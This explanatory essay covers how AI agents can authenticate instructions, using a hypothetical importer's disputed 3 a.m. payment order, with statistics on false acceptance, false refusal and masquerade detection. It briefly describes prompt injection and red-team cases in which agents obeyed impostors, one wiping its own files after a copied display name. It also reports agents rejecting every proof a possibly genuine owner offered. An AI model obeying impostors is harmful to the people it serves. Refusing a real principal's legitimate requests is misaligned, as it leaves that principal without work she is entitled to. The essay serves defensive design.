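# How AI agents can authenticate instructions from unpredictable principals

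## What it means to authenticate an instruction

Authenticating an instruction means establishing that it comes from the person it appears to come from. Banks and computer engineers have worked on this problem for decades, and anyone who builds or evaluates AI agents now faces it too. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks over many steps, which may include sending mail, changing files or moving money. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave such agents email accounts, a chat server, storage and a command line, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. In several of the failures they describe, an agent obeyed someone who had no authority over it.

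An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it should follow. The word comes from computer security, where its meaning is wider. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi et al., 1992) defines principals as "sources for requests", including people, machines, job roles, groups and encryption keys. AI developers use the narrower sense. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the term only for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Documents, search results and emails that the model reads are not principals, and it should treat any instructions in them as information.

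An impostor is anyone or anything that passes off an instruction as the principal's. A thief with a stolen password is an impostor, and so is an employee who signs the boss's name to an email. An impostor need not be a person. In prompt injection, an agent reads a web page or an invoice and mistakes some of the text for an instruction from its principal. A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, and Shapira and colleagues conclude from this that agents cannot reliably authenticate instructions. That seems right for a model that judges only by reading, but software outside the model can still check a signature before a payment goes out. Each instruction has to be authenticated, because a check at login does not establish that a sentence the agent reads in an attachment ten minutes later is the principal's.

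Suppose Mara runs an import business. She works at any hour, from several countries, and often changes her mind. Her AI agent handles her email and payments. At 3 a.m. office time, a message in her name arrives from her usual email address, telling the agent to pay $48,000 to a new supplier that day. The message has no digital signature or verification code.

Messages like this one are common in fraud. In business email compromise, criminals pose as a company's own staff or suppliers to get money sent. IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, puts the 2025 losses from this fraud at $3 billion, about a seventh of the nearly $21 billion in total losses reported in CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). Most of the money moved by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop.

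### Four questions about one message

Whether the agent should pay depends on four questions that are easy to run together:

- Did Mara send this?
- Is the sender allowed to have it done?
- Does Mara mean it?
- Is it wise?

Authentication answers only "Did Mara send this?".

In the model that Lampson and colleagues use, a guard controls access to each resource. Before the guard allows a request, authentication must establish its source and authorization must apply the rule about who may do what. If Mara's bookkeeper has a spending limit of $5,000 and requests a $48,000 payment from his own account, the agent can be certain who he is but should still not send the money. The rule can also limit Mara. If her company requires two people to approve large payments, a genuine order from her alone is not enough. The theory represents this kind of joint approval as a compound principal, A ∧ B, which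 makes a statement only if both A and B make it.

AI developers have put much of their effort into permission, or what each principal may tell an agent to do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic gives the most trust to itself, then to the businesses that deploy its models, then to users, though not as a strict hierarchy. Such a ranking helps only if the agent has correctly identified who sent the instruction. Anthropic tells its models to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, which is a sensible default but doesn't give them a way to test the claim.

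It is harder to establish whether Mara means the instruction. She may have mistyped the amount, a dictation program may have misheard it, or she may have given the instruction under coercion or come to regret it. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a request that passes the identity check even though the customer did not mean to make it. She is logged in to her bank in one browser window and clicks a malicious link in an email in another, which triggers a large transfer through her real session. One countermeasure in the same glossary is "authentication intent", which requires the user to do something deliberate, such as pressing a button, so that malware cannot log in on her behalf unnoticed. Pressing the button shows that she meant to identify herself, but not that she read the amount. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe a similar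 limit in *AI Identity* when they ask how outsiders can trust an agent. They find that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do, and they list the verification of intent among five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes.

A bad decision by the real Mara is still her decision. Anthropic asks its models to respect a user's right to decide matters within her own purview, and to voice concerns without overriding her. An agent that finds the payment foolish may conclude too quickly that the instruction is forged. That inference is sometimes sound, since fraudsters do ask for foolish things, but Mara buys from untested suppliers for a living, so a payment that looks foolish may be normal for her.

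Payment law already separates some of these questions. Under New York's commercial code, as given in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), an order is authorized if the customer authorized it or is bound by it under the law of agency. An order can also take effect as the customer's "whether or not authorized" if the bank and customer had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The customer may therefore have to pay a forged order that passes the procedure. This matters for Mara because her agent sits between her and the bank. If the agent holds the banking codes and a forged email fools it, the bank receives an order with the right codes, and its procedure won't detect the forgery.

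### The evidence an agent can have

An agent can look at how the sender behaves, at what the sender holds, and at which channel the message came through.

Behaviour includes when the principal sends instructions, how they word them, their usual payees and amounts, and sometimes how they physically type. NIST counts keystroke cadence, typing speed and the angle at which someone holds a phone as behavioural characteristics. An agent that receives finished emails sees none of these and must rely on timing, style and content. It can use past messages to build a behaviour profile, a statistical description of how the principal usually acts or writes, and score new instructions against it. This requires no effort from Mara, but anyone who has read her sent mail can study the same habits.

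The sender may hold a password, a phone or a cryptographic key. Security textbooks traditionally sort authentication factors into something you know, something you have and something you are. For an agent on the other end of a network connection, all three mostly amount to evidence that the sender possesses something. For example, Mara's fingerprint never reaches the agent. It unlocks her phone, which then uses a key stored inside it to respond to the agent. This proves what NIST calls possession and control of the authenticator, which someone else who picks up her unlocked phone may also have.

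The channel is the route a message takes: an email account, a chat identity, a phone line. Lampson and colleagues point out that nothing else ever addresses a computer directly, because there is "no direct path" from a person to a program. Every claim about who sent a message is therefore an inference from a channel to a person. They write it as a relation, A ⇒ B, read "A speaks for B": if A says something, we can believe that B says it too. Applied to Mara, the inference runs:

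1. Her email account speaks for Mara.
2. The account says "pay $48,000".
3. Therefore Mara says "pay $48,000".

The logic is valid, and the only weak point is line 1, which is false if someone has stolen the password. It is also false if Mara's assistant uses the account too, because the account then speaks for the office and the agent cannot tell which of the two is writing. The theory has a separate notation for hearsay, A | B, which means A quoting B. This does not establish that B said anything, because A "could be mistaken or lying". An email from the assistant that reads "Mara wants this paid" is the assistant quoting Mara, and an invoice stamped "approved by Mara" is the supplier quoting her.

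The line between channel and possession is thin, and Lampson and colleagues treat an encryption key as a channel in its own right. An agent can usefully compare channels by how hard it is for a stranger to gain access to them. A display name takes seconds to copy, and in the *Agents of Chaos* tests, someone using a copied name in a new private chat got an agent to wipe its own files. Under the version of New York's law that took effect on 3 June 2026, requiring orders to come from a phone number, IP address or email account the bank already knows is not by itself a security procedure, according to the New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* (2025). Codes, biometrics, encryption and callbacks can all form part of one. By that standard, the familiar address on Mara's 3 a.m. message would not be enough for a bank.

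### Two kinds of error

An agent makes a false refusal when it rejects an instruction that the principal really gave, and a false acceptance when it carries out an impostor's instruction as if it were the principal's.

Fingerprint readers show most simply why the two pull against each other. As NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* explains, a phone compares each new print with the one on file and computes a similarity score, then unlocks if the score is above a threshold. An agent that scores messages against a behaviour profile works the same way. With a threshold *t*:

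- false refusal rate = the probability that the score falls below *t*, given that the principal sent the message
- false acceptance rate = the probability that the score is *t* or higher, given that an impostor sent it

As *t* rises, the false refusal rate rises or stays the same, and the false acceptance rate falls or stays the same. Lowering *t* does the reverse. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes the same trade-off for biometric techniques in general. It explains that a false acceptance rate of 0.01 per cent means that on average one impostor in 10,000 is accepted.

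The trade-off is severe only where genuine and forged messages get similar scores. For a phone, NIST suggests that a good setting might let in a random stranger once in 10,000 tries and shut out the owner once in 100,000. Both rates can be that low because two prints of the same finger are much more alike than prints of different people. Mara's messages vary a lot, so a threshold high enough to stop a competent forger will also stop Mara quite often. Lowering it would block fewer of her messages but let in more forgeries. Better evidence, such as a key, can reduce both errors at once. Error rates also depend on the type of impostor. NIST measures deliberate impersonation, such as using a mould of someone's fingerprint, separately from chance matches, and a fraudster who has read a year of Mara's email is much more like a deliberate impersonator than a random stranger.

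Security engineers have usually preferred to err toward refusal. Lampson and colleagues want systems to be "fail-secure", meaning that if a component outside the trusted core breaks, the system may deny access it should have granted but must never grant access it should have denied. Anthropic, writing about assistants, holds that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe and that excessive caution has real downsides. Both positions are reasonable for the cases they were meant to cover. A file server that refuses a request usually causes a delay, whereas an agent that blocks a genuine deposit on the day it is due may lose Mara the shipment.

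In a test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to cooperate. They also rejected every other proof he offered, including photographs and questions only the owner could answer, on the grounds that he controlled the methods. They would have rejected a real owner who had lost his accounts in the same way.

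### What makes a principal variable

A variable principal is one whose genuine instructions differ widely in timing, style, content or consistency. Such people are not rare. Microsoft reports, from usage data for its own office software, that most employees send or receive more than 50 chat messages outside core working hours. The figure includes messages people only receive, so it overstates how many work late, but an unusual hour alone is still weak evidence of fraud.

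Mara also writes as the owner of the company, as its buyer and as a private person, from a phone, a laptop and occasionally a hotel computer. She changes her mind, and each reversal is a new instruction that somebody could forge; New York's rules for verifying payment orders also cover amendments and cancellations. She dictates some messages in a taxi, without punctuation, and writes others with an AI drafting tool, which produces smooth paragraphs unlike her own and which an impostor can also use.

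An account may also have several users. Song, Faklaris and colleagues (2019), in *Normal and Easy*, studied account sharing at work and attributed some of the difficulties to designs that assume one person per account. Wang, Faklaris and colleagues, in *‘It’s Problematic but I’m not Concerned’*, interviewed 23 members of workgroups at a US university and describe sharing as common there, though not officially sanctioned. These interviews are too few to show how common sharing is elsewhere, but they are enough to make "one account, one person" a poor default for a small business. A profile built from a shared account combines several people, so a message from any one of them can look unusual.

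For an agent it matters where the variation comes from:

**Random variation** is the part of a principal's behavior that the agent couldn't predict even if it looked up everything it could. Some nights Mara answers mail at 3 a.m. and some nights she doesn't, for no reason anyone could find. With more history, the agent can measure this variation more accurately but can't reduce it.

**Variation that context explains** looks random until the agent has the missing fact. If the office is in New York and Mara is in Hong Kong, a message that arrives at 3 a.m. in winter was sent at 4 p.m. her time. A cancelled order may make sense once the agent sees that the exchange rate moved. The agent has to get this context from a source the sender does not control. An explanation in the message itself ("at a trade fair, phone dead, please just pay it") is very weak evidence, because impostors write such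 explanations too. Even Mara's calendar is doubtful if an intruder has access to the same account.

**Gradual drift** is a lasting change in what is normal. Mara might move into a new product line, hire someone to draft her letters, and start making larger payments. An agent that relies on a two-year-old profile will reject her instructions more and more often, so it has to update the profile. If it updates too readily, an impostor can shift the profile by sending small, harmless orders for a month before requesting a large payment.

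### What Mara's agent knows at 3 a.m.

The agent has the text of the message, the time it arrived and the address it came from. It also has the payment records, which contain no earlier payment to this supplier, and her history, which includes night-time orders, new suppliers, same-day deadlines and orders she cancelled a few hours after giving them.

The agent does not know who typed the message or whether Mara is awake, and it has no independent evidence of which country she is in. Someone else may have her password, or her assistant may have written the message with her permission. The supplier may not exist, and if it does, the bank account in the message may belong to someone else. Even proof that Mara wrote every word would not show that the account is the supplier's, because she could be passing on details from a fraudulent invoice in good faith.

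## Judging identity by behaviour: what the mathematics allows

Mara's agent has a long history of her instructions on file, so it can at least check whether the 3 a.m. message looks like her. To put a number on the comparison, it goes through four steps:

1. It chooses features that it can measure in every instruction, such as the amount, the hour, the length of the message and whether Mara has paid this supplier before.
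2. It works out from her history what is usual for each feature. The result is her behaviour profile.
3. It measures how far the new instruction lies from the usual value. If her average payment is $20,000 and the agent counts each $14,000 above that as one unit, a payment of $48,000 scores 2.
4. It adds up the features, giving more weight to those that tell people apart well, and gets a single deviation score.

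A score near zero means the message is ordinary, and the agent raises an alarm when the score is above its threshold. A fingerprint reader's similarity score works the other way, with a low score meaning a poor match. Suppose for now that the agent refuses every message that raises an alarm. The detection rate is then the share of impostors' messages that raise an alarm, or 1 minus the false acceptance rate.

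It is harder to work out what is usual for a principal who keeps doing new things. Mara has never paid the supplier in the 3 a.m. message, so a simple count gives that payee a probability of zero, making any new supplier look infinitely suspicious. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, had the same problem scoring LinkedIn logins, because people often log in from an internet address they have never used before. They reserve some probability for things that haven't happened yet. If a person has logged in once from each of nine addresses, and the system allows for three unseen ones, each of the twelve gets a probability of 1/12. How much to reserve is a judgement. One of their settings made a login from a new country half as probable as one from a familiar address, which they considered far too lenient. Mara is always finding new suppliers, so her reserve has to be large,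 but that also makes an invented supplier look normal.

Freeman and colleagues also multiply the probabilities of separate features as if they were independent, because exact combinations are usually too rare to count. They note that this assumption isn't quite true of their own data. It could badly mislead an agent that works for a traveller. When Mara is in Hong Kong, an odd hour and a foreign network occur together, so the agent would count one trip as two separate oddities.

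### A steady principal and a variable one

A simple example shows how much a principal's variability weakens authentication. Suppose the principal's genuine scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*, so a larger *s* means a more variable principal. Impostors' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The principal tolerates a false refusal rate of 1%.

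One per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so the agent has to set its threshold at 2.33 × *s*. The detection rate is then 1 − Φ(2.33*s* − 3), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *x*.

| *s* | Threshold for 1% false refusals | Impostors detected | False refusals if the threshold stays at 2.33 |
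|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 75% | 1% |
| 2 | 4.65 | 5% | 12% |
| 3 | 6.98 | under 0.01% | 22% |

At *s* = 1 the threshold is a little below the middle of the impostors' scores, so most of them score above it. At *s* = 2 it is so high that only the clumsiest forgeries reach it. The agent could keep the threshold at 2.33 and still catch 75% of impostors, but it would then refuse about one in eight genuine instructions at *s* = 2 and more than one in five at *s* = 3. If Mara gives her agent 30 instructions a day, it would refuse between three and seven of them daily, compared with about one every three days for a steady principal.

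Measuring each principal's deviations in units of her own standard deviation would not change any error rate in the table. Mara's scores would then have a standard deviation of 1, but the impostors' average would shrink from 3 to 3/*s*.

The gap of 3 between Mara and the impostors is generous. *PromptPrint* (2026), a study of how well people's prompts to language models identify them, reports a separation of about 0.95 on a comparable scale for writing style. With a gap that small, a threshold set for 1% false refusals would catch only about 8% of impostors, even at *s* = 1.

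### How overlap limits every test

A threshold on a deviation score is only one possible rule, and a cleverer one might do better. The best rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the instruction is forged than if it is genuine:

- likelihood ratio = P(evidence | forged) / P(evidence | genuine)

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, for any given false refusal rate, an agent catches the most impostors by refusing the messages with the highest likelihood ratios. At *s* = 1, these are the messages with the highest deviation scores, so no other use of the score can beat 75%.

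There is also a limit that applies to every rule. It depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of outcomes. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For any test:

- false refusal rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

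The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves this as follows. For any rule, let *R* be the set of messages that it refuses. The false refusal rate is the probability that a genuine message falls in *R*, and the false acceptance rate is 1 minus the probability that a forged message does. The sum of the two rates is therefore 1 minus the difference between those probabilities, and by definition that difference cannot exceed the total variation distance.

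Only new evidence can lower this limit, so replacing the formula with a language model does not get around it. The limit applies to every rule that uses the score if the distributions describe the score, and to anything that reads the message, however intelligent, if they describe the whole message and everything that came with it.

The total variation distance between two normal distributions that both have standard deviation 1 is 2Φ(gap/2) − 1. *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (Hait, 2026) uses this formula to show when no statistical procedure can tell two groups of effects apart. With a gap of 3, the distance is about 0.87, so the two error rates must add up to at least 13%. If one distribution's standard deviation, *s*, increases while the other stays at 1, this minimum rises to about 29% at *s* = 2 and 35% at *s* = 3.

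Those minimums look much milder than the figures in the table because, as *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) points out, the bound restricts only the sum of the two error rates, not how the errors divide between them. At *s* = 3, the rule that reaches a sum of 35% lets through only 7% of impostors but refuses 28% of Mara's own instructions, which she would not tolerate for long.

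If Mara insists on 1% false refusals, the likelihood ratio gives a stricter limit. At *s* = 3, no score is more than about 5.3 times as probable from an impostor as from her, so a rule that refuses 1% of her messages can catch at most about 5.3% of an impostor's. At *s* = 2 the ceiling is about 9%. Both ceilings are higher than the simple threshold's catch rate, but missing about nine forgeries in ten is still poor protection.

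### When the impostor is too regular

At *s* = 3, the rule with the lowest total error refuses only scores between about 1.4 and 5.3, and accepts anything stranger. This seems backwards, but it follows from the two distributions. A score of 6 is four times as probable from Mara as from an impostor, because her messages scatter widely and the impostors' cluster around 3. If she varied even more, the clustering would be easier to spot. At *s* = 10 her scores would spread so thinly that relatively few fell where the impostors' do, and the smallest possible sum of errors would drop back to about 19%. So the difficulty comes from the overlap between the two distributions, and a larger variance can either increase or reduce it. (With false refusals at 1%, even the best rule at *s* = 10 would catch only about a tenth of impostors.)

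An impostor may be more regular than the principal. Mara sends payment orders at all hours and in varied wording. A fraudster's script might send polite, well-punctuated ones at nine every morning. Although each message would look ordinary on its own, the series would look nothing like hers.

To use this, the agent needs to know how impostors behave. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, points out that, in general, setting thresholds optimally requires knowing the distributions both in normal use and under attack. Mara's agent has plenty of data on Mara but may never have seen a forgery. Data from elsewhere goes out of date quickly. Herley and Schechter (2019), in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale*, a study of password guessing at large websites, expect attackers' behaviour to change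 enormously, partly because a few people are responsible for much of it and partly because they change it deliberately to avoid detection. Old login records are also of little help, because nobody can reliably label them as genuine or malicious.

Judging identity by behaviour also depends on the impostor not imitating the principal. The basic formula in Freeman and colleagues assumes that an attacker behaves the same way whoever owns the account. They consider that reasonable for someone who tries thousands of stolen passwords, but it fails for someone who has spent a month reading Mara's mail. Suppose imitation lowers the impostor's average score from 3 to 1. Even if the principal is perfectly steady, with *s* = 1, an agent with 1% false refusals would then catch only about 9% of the forgeries. In a simulation by Freeman and colleagues, copying the victim's browser and country cut detection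 from 99% to 74%, at a false alarm rate of 10%. If the copy is perfect, the total variation distance is zero and the agent can do no better than refusing messages at random.

To forge a single message, an attacker does not have to reproduce Mara's whole pattern. He needs only one plausible message, and a variable principal gives him more kinds to choose from.

The principal's protection comes from whatever part of the evidence an impostor finds hard to copy. Engineers have studied this in settings unrelated to writing style. Maurer (2000), in *Authentication theory and hypothesis testing*, treats message authentication as this kind of statistical test and derives lower bounds on a forger's chance of success. Tu and Lai (2018), in *Keyless Authentication and Authenticated Capacity*, describe a scheme for two parties who share no secret key. It uses the noise in their communication channel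 to produce a signal that an adversary has trouble replicating. Anyone with access to Mara's sent mail can see her habits, so those habits offer much weaker protection.

### Why most alarms are false

A detection rate does not tell the agent how likely it is that a particular alarm is right. That also depends on the base rate, meaning how common forgeries are to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the two:

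- P(forged | alarm) = P(forged) × P(alarm | forged) / [P(forged) × P(alarm | forged) + P(genuine) × P(alarm | genuine)]

Suppose one instruction in 10,000 is forged. For the steady principal, the test detects 75% of forgeries and wrongly flags 1% of genuine instructions. Out of a million instructions, 100 are forged, and 75 of those set off an alarm. Of the 999,900 genuine instructions, 9,999 also set off an alarm. So only 75 of the 10,074 alarms, or about one in 134, are correct. For the principal with *s* = 2, where detection is 5%, about one alarm in 2,000 is correct.

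Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* makes this argument about software that watches computer networks for intruders. He imagines a site that produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, the software can raise at most one false alarm per 100,000 records, even if it catches every intrusion. At one false alarm per 1,000 records, about 2% of alarms are real, and he expects that nobody will care about them by then. Mara would probably stop caring too if her agent stopped her 133 times over her own instructions for every forgery it found.

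The same calculation is quicker with odds, and Herley and Schechter use it in that form:

- odds of forgery after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds of forgery before it

An alarm that goes off for 75% of forgeries and 1% of genuine instructions has a likelihood ratio of 75. If the odds of forgery are 1 to 9,999 beforehand, they become about 1 to 133 when the alarm goes off. If it detects only 5% of forgeries, with the same false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio is 5.

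The odds form also shows how little the agent can learn when no alarm goes off. For the steady principal, the absence of an alarm cuts the odds of forgery by about three quarters. For the principal with *s* = 2, it cuts them by only 4%, since 95% of forgeries and 99% of genuine instructions set off no alarm. An agent that treats "no alarm" as proof that the message came from Mara is relying almost entirely on forgeries being rare.

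A good reply to Axelsson is that forgeries are not spread evenly. A fraudster wants money or passwords and has little reason to forge a request to move a lunch. Herley and Schechter found the share of malicious traffic so uneven that they warn against assuming any fixed figure. It might be 50% at some times and 1% at others, and some ranges of internet addresses may send only attacks while others send none. The right base rate for the 3 a.m. message is therefore the rate of forgery among urgent requests to pay new suppliers, which must be well above the rate among all messages in Mara's name.

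If one such payment order in 100 were forged and the check detected 75% of forgeries, 43% of its alarms would be right, and most people would take them seriously. If it detected only 5%, about one alarm in 21 would be right. The reply shows that behavioural checks can work for steady principals, but for variable ones it mostly shows which kinds of instruction need another form of check, whether or not there was an alarm.

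The agent also needs an estimate of the base rate. Herley and Schechter estimate it by finding the part of the traffic with the fewest attacks and using that to represent normal behaviour. This works because the habits of millions of independent users average out and change slowly. Mara is one person, so her agent would have to borrow a figure from her bank, or from a provider that sees many businesses like hers.

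### What more data can recover

Some of Mara's variability comes from mixing contexts in which her behaviour is fairly regular. She is brisk when she buys stock and chatty when she books her own travel. A user in *PromptPrint* likewise writes shorter, more commanding sentences with more digits when asking for code than when asking about facts. An agent can therefore keep a separate profile for each context and compare each instruction only with others from the same context.

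Accounting for context could improve detection a lot. The total variance of her scores is the average variance within contexts plus the variance between context averages. At *s* = 3, the total variance is 9. If differences between contexts account for 8 of that, the standard deviation within each context is only 1. Detection then rises from almost nothing back to 75%, as long as impostors still score about 3 above what is normal for the context.

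Splitting the history by context has three limits. First, it leaves fewer examples in each profile. Freeman and colleagues handle sparse data by falling back on a broader group, for instance from a single internet address to the provider and then to the country, but a broader group brings back the wider spread. Second, the agent has to establish the context from something other than the message. If it accepts any instruction that fits at least one of Mara's profiles, a forger can write to suit the loosest one. Third, separate profiles don't reduce random variation within a context. The relevant context for the $48,000 payment is urgent first payments to unknown suppliers. Mara's history contains relatively few of these, and they probably differ a lot from each other.

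Pooling several messages reduces the effect of random variation. If one person sent all of them and the scores are independent, the agent can multiply the likelihood ratios or average the scores. Averaging *n* scores divides the standard deviation by the square root of *n*. With false refusals still at 1%, the agent can catch 91% of impostors with four messages at *s* = 2, and 98% with nine messages at *s* = 3. So the agent can still recognise a variable principal if it has enough messages. It will probably detect someone who takes over Mara's account and writes as her for a week, unless he is a very good mimic. Axelsson accepts that his estimate of ten records per intrusion is less well founded for this kind of intruder, who may leave far more traces.

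The scores are rarely independent, though. For example, a trade fair can make a whole week of Mara's messages look strange. If every pair of her scores has a correlation of 0.5, averaging nine of them reduces the noise no more than averaging two independent scores would. Averaging also assumes that all the messages came from one sender. If an intruder slips one forged order in among Mara's own emails, her genuine messages pull the average back towards normal, which makes the forgery harder to detect.

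The agent also has to wait for the messages to arrive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long a security team should wait before acting on a suspicious signal. In its simulations, a simple waiting policy does better than common alternatives, such as acting after a set number of alarms. Waiting makes sense when an intruder is exploring a network and will produce more signals. But the 3 a.m. message asks for a payment the same day, and a fraudster who gets the $48,000 has no reason to write again.

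## How well behaviour and writing style have identified people in tests

How well a behaviour profile can protect a principal depends on how much her habits differ from an impostor's, which has to be measured. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, ran an experiment whose data many later researchers have reused. They recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users of Unix, an operating system that people control by typing commands. They chose 50 users at random as the people to protect and used the other 20 as impostors.

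Each profile came from a user's first 5,000 commands, and the researchers divided the rest into blocks of 100. A colleague then inserted blocks from the impostors at random points. The people running the detection methods did not know the number or location of these blocks. The 40 intrusions made up just under 5% of the test data, and 21 of the 50 users had none.

The impostors were ordinary users doing their own work, and the recordings contained only the names of commands, not the files they acted on. Schonlau and colleagues call this a worst case, because a real intruder would probably stand out more than another ordinary user does. The test was easy in one respect, though, because no impostor had studied his victim or tried to imitate him.

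| Method | What it measures | False alarms | Impostor blocks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands that are new for this user and rare among all users | 1.4% | 60.6% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Which command follows which | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Longer sequences, or simple frequencies when many commands are unfamiliar | 3.2% | 50.7% |
| Compression | How much extra space the new commands need when compressed together with the old ones | 5.0% | 65.8% |
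| Sequence-Match | How closely the last ten commands match sequences in the user's history | 3.7% | 63.2% |
| IPAM | How often the next command is among the four most expected | 2.7% | 58.9% |

The first four methods had a target of 1% false alarms, and all four exceeded it, the Bayes method by nearly seven times the target rate. Their developers had set the thresholds using each user's past behaviour, and a threshold that fits past behaviour may not fit what the user does next.

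Schonlau and colleagues adjusted the thresholds afterwards to compare the methods fairly. The best methods then missed about 70% of impostor blocks at a 1% false alarm rate and about 30% at a 5% rate. Error rates would be similar if the average scores of a steady principal and an impostor were about two standard deviations apart.

With false alarms at 1%, most methods caught 15% to 30% of intrusions in the first block and 40% to 50% after about ten blocks, or 1,000 commands. Ten independent scores would have caught nearly all of them, but the scores were far from independent. False alarms often came in long runs, and an intruder often set off either all of the first four methods or none of them. Schonlau and colleagues conclude that none of the six methods could sensibly be the only means of detecting intruders.

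### Personal thresholds and profile updates

With the uniqueness method, one threshold for everybody tended to give a better trade-off between false alarms and misses than personal thresholds, even though an erratic principal would seem to need her own. Schonlau and colleagues suggest that this may be because the score means the same thing for every user. For example, a negative score shows that the block contains few or no new commands.

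Personal thresholds are also hard to estimate. The compression method had only 50 blocks of history for each user, too few to find the level that just 1% of that user's blocks exceed. Its designers instead added a margin, calculated from all users' data, to each user's average. Mara's agent would have the same trouble, because it has few examples of the unusual messages that should determine her threshold.

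Updating a profile also risks adding an impostor's habits to it. An impostor who types mostly common commands can get a low score, and the few rare commands he types are then added to the user's profile. To prevent this, the uniqueness method updated the profile only with blocks that scored below a second threshold, set well under the alarm level. The Bayes method waited for three low-scoring blocks in a row and added only the middle one.

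This caution can cause the opposite problem. The compression method left high-scoring blocks out of its updates, so the average score in the profile tended to fall, and the threshold fell with it. Eventually, normal variation started to look like an intrusion. Suppose Mara's agent updates her profile with only the most typical 90% of her messages and sets the alarm threshold so that 1% of those messages exceed it. About 11% of her genuine messages will then set off the alarm. If the agent repeats the step with the messages that still pass, the figure rises to about 21%.

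Whether updating helps therefore depends on the method. Compression and Sequence-Match did better without it, while uniqueness and the hybrid method did better with it. An agent can avoid both dangers if it has another way to confirm which messages are genuine. It can then add Mara's strangest real instructions to the profile and keep the impostor's out, however each message scores.

### Why some people are harder to protect

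*Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection* (Ben Salem and Stolfo) lists later results on the same Unix data. One of the best came from Maxion and Townsend, who used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that multiplies the probabilities of individual commands. With updating, it caught 61.5% of impostor blocks with a false alarm rate of 1.3%. The uniqueness method had caught less than two-thirds as many at about the same false alarm rate. Without updating, the classifier caught 66.2% of impostor blocks but raised false alarms on 4.6% of genuine ones.

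Maxion and Townsend also wanted to know what caused the remaining errors. The original arrangement of the data made this difficult, because each user faced different impostors or none at all. A user with few missed intrusions might have had a distinctive profile or an impostor who was easy to detect. The researchers therefore ran a "1v49" experiment, which tested each user against the other 49. Their error analysis examined why some victims are more vulnerable than others and why some impostors are more successful.

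Biometrics researchers had already named such people after animals. According to *Revisiting Doddington's Zoo* (Poh, Bengio and Ross, 2006), Doddington and colleagues made the first systematic study of these differences in 1998, for systems that recognise people by voice. Sheep are the ordinary users, for whom the system works well. Goats match their own records poorly, so the system often refuses them. Lambs are easy to impersonate, and wolves are good at impersonating others.

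*The Biometric Menagerie* (Yager and Dunstone, 2010) added four types of people, defined by how well they match both themselves and others. Worms match themselves poorly and others well, so they are prone to both false rejections and false matches. Doves match themselves well and others poorly. Chameleons match everyone well, and phantoms match everyone poorly, including themselves.

Judged by timing and payees, Mara is what biometrics researchers call a "goat", a user whose genuine messages often match her own history poorly. If her history is so broad that other people's messages fit it about as well as her own, she becomes a "worm", and no threshold separates her messages from theirs well.

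There is fair evidence that such people exist. To test for worms, researchers can take the quarter of users who match themselves worst and the quarter who match others best, then count the users in both groups. If the two traits were unrelated, about one user in 16 would be in both, so a clear excess would suggest that worms are a real type. Yager and Dunstone devised a statistical test for their user types and applied it to faces, fingerprints, irises, speech and typing rhythm. Poh and colleagues got better results from speaker recognition by adjusting scores for each user's own characteristics, which would be hard to explain if users differed only by chance.

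The objection is that the types are unstable. In iris recognition, a person's type can change with the system's settings, and the types overlap so much that people belong to them only by degree. The Unix data support this objection, since different methods tended to raise false alarms for different users. It is therefore best to call someone a "goat" only with respect to a particular measurement. This helps Mara slightly, because she may be a goat when measured by the times she writes and a sheep on some other measure.

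### The best result so far

Ben Salem and Stolfo picked a trait on which owners and thieves ought to differ. Someone who owns a computer knows roughly where her files are, while a thief has to look around. For an average of four days, they recorded 18 students on the students' own Windows computers. For every two minutes of activity, their model used three figures:

- the number of actions involving a search tool
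- the number of files touched
- the share of actions spent browsing through folders

The researchers had volunteers act as impostors by giving them 15 minutes at a computer that supposedly belonged to a co-worker. The volunteers received a story about money troubles and the co-worker's undeserved promotion, and had to look for information they could use for financial gain. They knew the researchers were monitoring them and tried to hide what they were doing. Many avoided the search tool, and some cleared the browser history.

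The model flagged every two-minute period of impostor activity and only 1.1% of the owners' periods. This is far better than any result on the Unix data and is the strongest evidence that behaviour can identify people well. It suggests that a person who is unpredictable in most ways can still be easy to tell from an impostor if someone measures the right behaviour.

It is less clear how well the result would carry over to ordinary use. An eight-hour day has 240 two-minute periods, so a rate of 1.1% means two or three false alarms a day. For owners who had supplied little data, the rate was between 11% and 15%.

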